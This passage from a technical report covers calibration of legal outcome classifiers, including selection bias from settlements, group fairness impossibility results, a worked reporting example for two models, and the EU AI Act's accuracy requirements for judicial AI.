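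Part of the reason may be that a wrong forecast can prevent anyone from discovering the error. Five of the weak claimants who stayed at home would have won, but no court record will show it. Similarly, if a judge detains a defendant because a tool predicts that the defendant will not return to court, nobody learns whether the prediction was right, whereas the court can see when a released defendant disappears. Bail tools are only an analogy, since they typically predict behaviour from a few facts about the defendant, while legal text classifiers predict rulings.

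Stiglitz points to a harm that even accurate forecasts could cause. Courts adapt the law through cases that would probably lose under existing doctrine, and parties who rely on predictions are likely to settle those cases. Overconfidence would make this worse, because a campaign group might fund a test case with a 10% chance of winning, but not if the model put that chance at 1%.

The harm is therefore plausible but unmeasured, which is enough to justify adding a few lines on calibration to a paper, but not, for example, banning uncalibrated tools.

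### Legal test sets are large enough

A researcher can check a forecast more precisely when more cases received it. If a share f of n cases succeeds, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). For the tribunal's 50 strong claims, this gives a success rate of 70% plus or minus 13 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 strong claims. Legal aid claims rated "marginal" are forecast to succeed 45% to 50% of the time, and checking that to within 2.5 points would take about 1,500 of them.

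The LexGLUE test set has 1,000 human rights cases, so with ten equal bins, each bin's success rate would have a margin of up to 10 points. The average forecast over the whole set has a margin of about 3 points. A test set of this size can detect overconfidence like that of Xu and colleagues' Legal-BERT, whose ECE was about 24 points, but not an error of 3 or 4 points in part of the range.

Courts also change. Santosh and colleagues trained on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested on cases from 2017 to 2019, which is better than a random split, but a lawyer who uses the model today needs forecasts for cases several years later still. Suppose that the tribunal's success rate falls from 40% to 30%, while successful claims still look like earlier successful claims and failed ones like earlier failed ones. Strong claims then succeed 60% of the time, and model A's 70% is 10 points too high. A developer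 can correct this by multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

(0.70/0.30) × (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.40/0.60) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%

The correction needs the new base rate, which becomes clear only after the tribunal has decided a fair number of claims.

Settlement is the hardest problem because it removes cases from the record, mostly one-sided ones if Priest and Klein are right. Stiglitz points out that a 50% win rate among litigated cases could come from evenly matched cases or from an equal mix of sure winners and sure losers.

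Suppose that the employers in 20 of the tribunal's 50 strong claims settle because they know of a damaging document that the claim form does not mention. All 20 claimants would have won. Of the 30 strong claims left in the record, 15 succeed. Model A's 70% is right across all 50 strong claims but looks 20 points too high on the 30 judged ones. A model trained on the judged claims would predict 50% and look perfectly calibrated. A claimant who used it when filing would accept £55,000 for a claim worth £70,000 on average.

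The distortion arises only when the parties settle using information that the text lacks. If they used only the text, strong claims that reached judgment would still succeed 70% of the time. No test set can show the size of the distortion, because nobody observes how a settled claim would have ended. Prediction tools could also change the distortion, since the forecasts in Mexico nearly doubled the settlement rate and so changed which cases reached a judge.

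A calibration figure for a legal classifier is therefore approximate, and it applies to cases from a stated period that went to judgment. Most of these limits affect F1 as well, since it uses the same cases and outcomes.

### Calibration for groups of litigants

A model that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated for every group. Suppose that claimants with a lawyer bring 25 of the 50 strong claims and win 20 of them, while claimants without a lawyer bring the other 25 and win 15. Model A's forecast of 70% matches the overall rate, so its ECE is 0, but it is 10 points too low for the represented claimants and 10 points too high for the others. A researcher would find this only by drawing a reliability diagram for each group. Each group also needs a large test set, because the 20-point gap between two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about 25 points.

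Calibrating the model within each group leads to a second difficulty. Suppose instead that strong claims succeed 70% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time in both groups, but that represented claimants bring most of the strong claims. Model A is then calibrated within each group. Its labels at a threshold of 0.5 nevertheless treat the groups very differently:

| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer |
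|---|---|---|
| Strong claims | 40 | 10 |
| Weak claims | 10 | 40 |
| Base rate | 58% (29 of 50) | 22% (11 of 50) |
| Successful claims labelled failures | 3% (1 of 29) | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Failed claims labelled successes | 57% (12 of 21) | 8% (3 of 39) |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that such differences are unavoidable. Let r be a group's base rate, m the share of its successful claims that the model misses, and v the precision. The share of failed claims that the model labels successes must then be:

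r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For represented claimants this gives 1.38 × 0.43 × 0.97, or 57%. If two groups have the same precision and the same share of missed successes but different base rates, their results must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a related result for the probabilities themselves. Let y be the average forecast for a group's successful claims and x the average for its failed ones. Calibration makes the group's average forecast equal to its base rate:

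ry + (1 − r)x = r, which gives y = 1 − x(1 − r)/r

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

The dispute behind both papers was about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups.

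For legal outcome classifiers, the conflict is a reason to report group calibration and group error rates together. A claimant weighing an offer needs a probability that is right for people in the same position, and equal error rates would not help. A legal aid body that rejects claims labelled "failure" should care that it turns away 36% of the unrepresented claimants who would have won. It could set a lower threshold for them and use calibrated probabilities to see how much less likely the extra claims are to succeed. Whether to do so is a policy question that no score can settle. If unrepresented claimants lose more often because they have no lawyer, a calibrated forecast reflects how the tribunal treats them rather than the merits of their claims.

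### A precise percentage before a judge

A forecast of 73.4% looks more precise than any legal test set can justify, and a judge may defer to it. The CCBE (2025), which represents European bars, told an EU consultation that even a court's use of AI to find case law should count as high-risk, because judges might "rubber-stamp" the result. The CCBE raised this as a concern and did not measure the effect.

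The worry applies at least as much to labels, since "this claim will fail" expresses no doubt, while "about 30%" does. Developers can also publish calibration without showing judges a number. If they do show one, they can use the test results to decide how far to round it. For example, an estimate based on 50 strong claims could honestly be given as "roughly 60% to 80%", but "73.4%" would imply too much precision.

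A more serious problem is that judges who follow a forecast make it come true. If the tribunal adopted the models' labels as its rulings, all strong claims would succeed, all weak ones would fail, and both models would have a perfect F1. On the new rulings, model B's ECE would drop from 0.19 to 0.01, and model A's would rise from 0 to 0.20. Model B, the overconfident one, would look well calibrated only because the judges had followed its labels. Researchers should therefore measure calibration on cases that judges decided without seeing the forecast.

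Stiglitz also warns that reliance on prediction could displace judicial reasoning. A forecast describes what courts usually do, which is not a legal reason to do it again. These are good reasons not to show outcome forecasts to the judge deciding the case, but they don't justify leaving calibration out of the documentation.

### What a sound report contains

A reader should be able to tell from a paper what the classifier predicts, for which cases, and how far to trust its probabilities. The following items are enough for most legal classifiers:

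- the number of test cases, their dates, the base rate, and whether the input text predates the decision
- the Brier score and the skill score
- a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each bin
- ECE, with the type and number of bins and the value that a calibrated model would show by chance
- F1 with precision and recall, the threshold, and how the researchers chose it
- calibration and error rates for each group of litigants that the data identify
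- a paired bootstrap interval for each difference between models

Researchers should choose the threshold on validation cases or fix it in advance, because choosing it to maximise F1 on the test set overstates the model's performance.

The paired bootstrap estimates how much a difference between two models depends on the particular test cases:

1. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all.
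2. Score both models on this same draw and subtract one score from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For the tribunal's claims, model B's Brier score is 0.046 worse than model A's, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.09. If the scores were treated as coming from two separate sets of 100 claims, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.13 and would not rule out a tie. Pairing the scores by claim narrows the interval because a hard claim raises both models' scores. When one case supplies several predictions, such as one for each article of the human rights convention, the researcher should resample whole cases. The interval does not include the variation from retraining a model.

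This is the report for models A and B, using the two groups from the table above:

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 claims, 40% succeed | the same |
| Brier score (base-rate forecast: 0.24) | 0.150 | 0.196 |
| Brier skill score | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Reliability diagram, 50 claims at each point | (0.10, 0.10), (0.70, 0.70) | (0.01, 0.10), (0.99, 0.70) |
| ECE, ten bins of equal width | 0 | 0.19 |
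| ECE by chance if calibrated | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| F1 at 0.5, fixed in advance | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Precision and recall | 0.70 and 0.875 | 0.70 and 0.875 |
| ECE with a lawyer / without | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.13 |
| Missed successes with a lawyer / without | 3% / 36% | 3% / 36% |
| Brier score, B minus A | | 0.046 (0.01 to 0.09) |

Both models have the same error rates by group, but the probabilities show that model B misleads represented claimants more, because they bring most of the strong claims, where its error is largest.

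### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the instructions for use of a system classed as high-risk to state its levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". It doesn't specify a metric, but calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The technical documentation must also describe the accuracy metrics, according to appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, which recommends an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, as an overview of measures for classifiers.

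Point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a set of facts, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a tool that suggests text for a judgment based on similar past cases. A classifier that gives a judge the likely outcome would probably also fall under point 8(a), since the guidelines do not require a system to recommend a decision. A tool that sorts incoming claims by type can qualify for an exemption, unless it also makes substantive recommendations on admissibility.

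The draft guidelines exclude systems for the parties and their lawyers from point 8(a). The category would therefore not cover a claimant's settlement tool, where a wrong probability most directly costs someone money. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when final.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets these dates:

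| System under Annex III | Date |
|---|---|
| New systems, and older ones whose design changes significantly after the rules apply | 2 December 2027 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities, even if unchanged | 2 August 2030 |

Courts presumably count as public authorities, so a classifier that a court already uses could go without a declared accuracy metric until 2030.

Technical standards may supply the missing detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts only one such standard so far, on quality management. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a planned standard on accuracy, but it is not specific to any sector and may contain little about courts.

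Under the wording of Article 15, the provider of model B could declare only an F1 of 0.778, which would make its instructions look as good as model A's. A regulator could object that F1 is not the "relevant" metric for a system that displays probabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, supports that reading by urging providers to describe performance without misleading statements. But neither text mentions calibration, and no court has yet had to decide the point.
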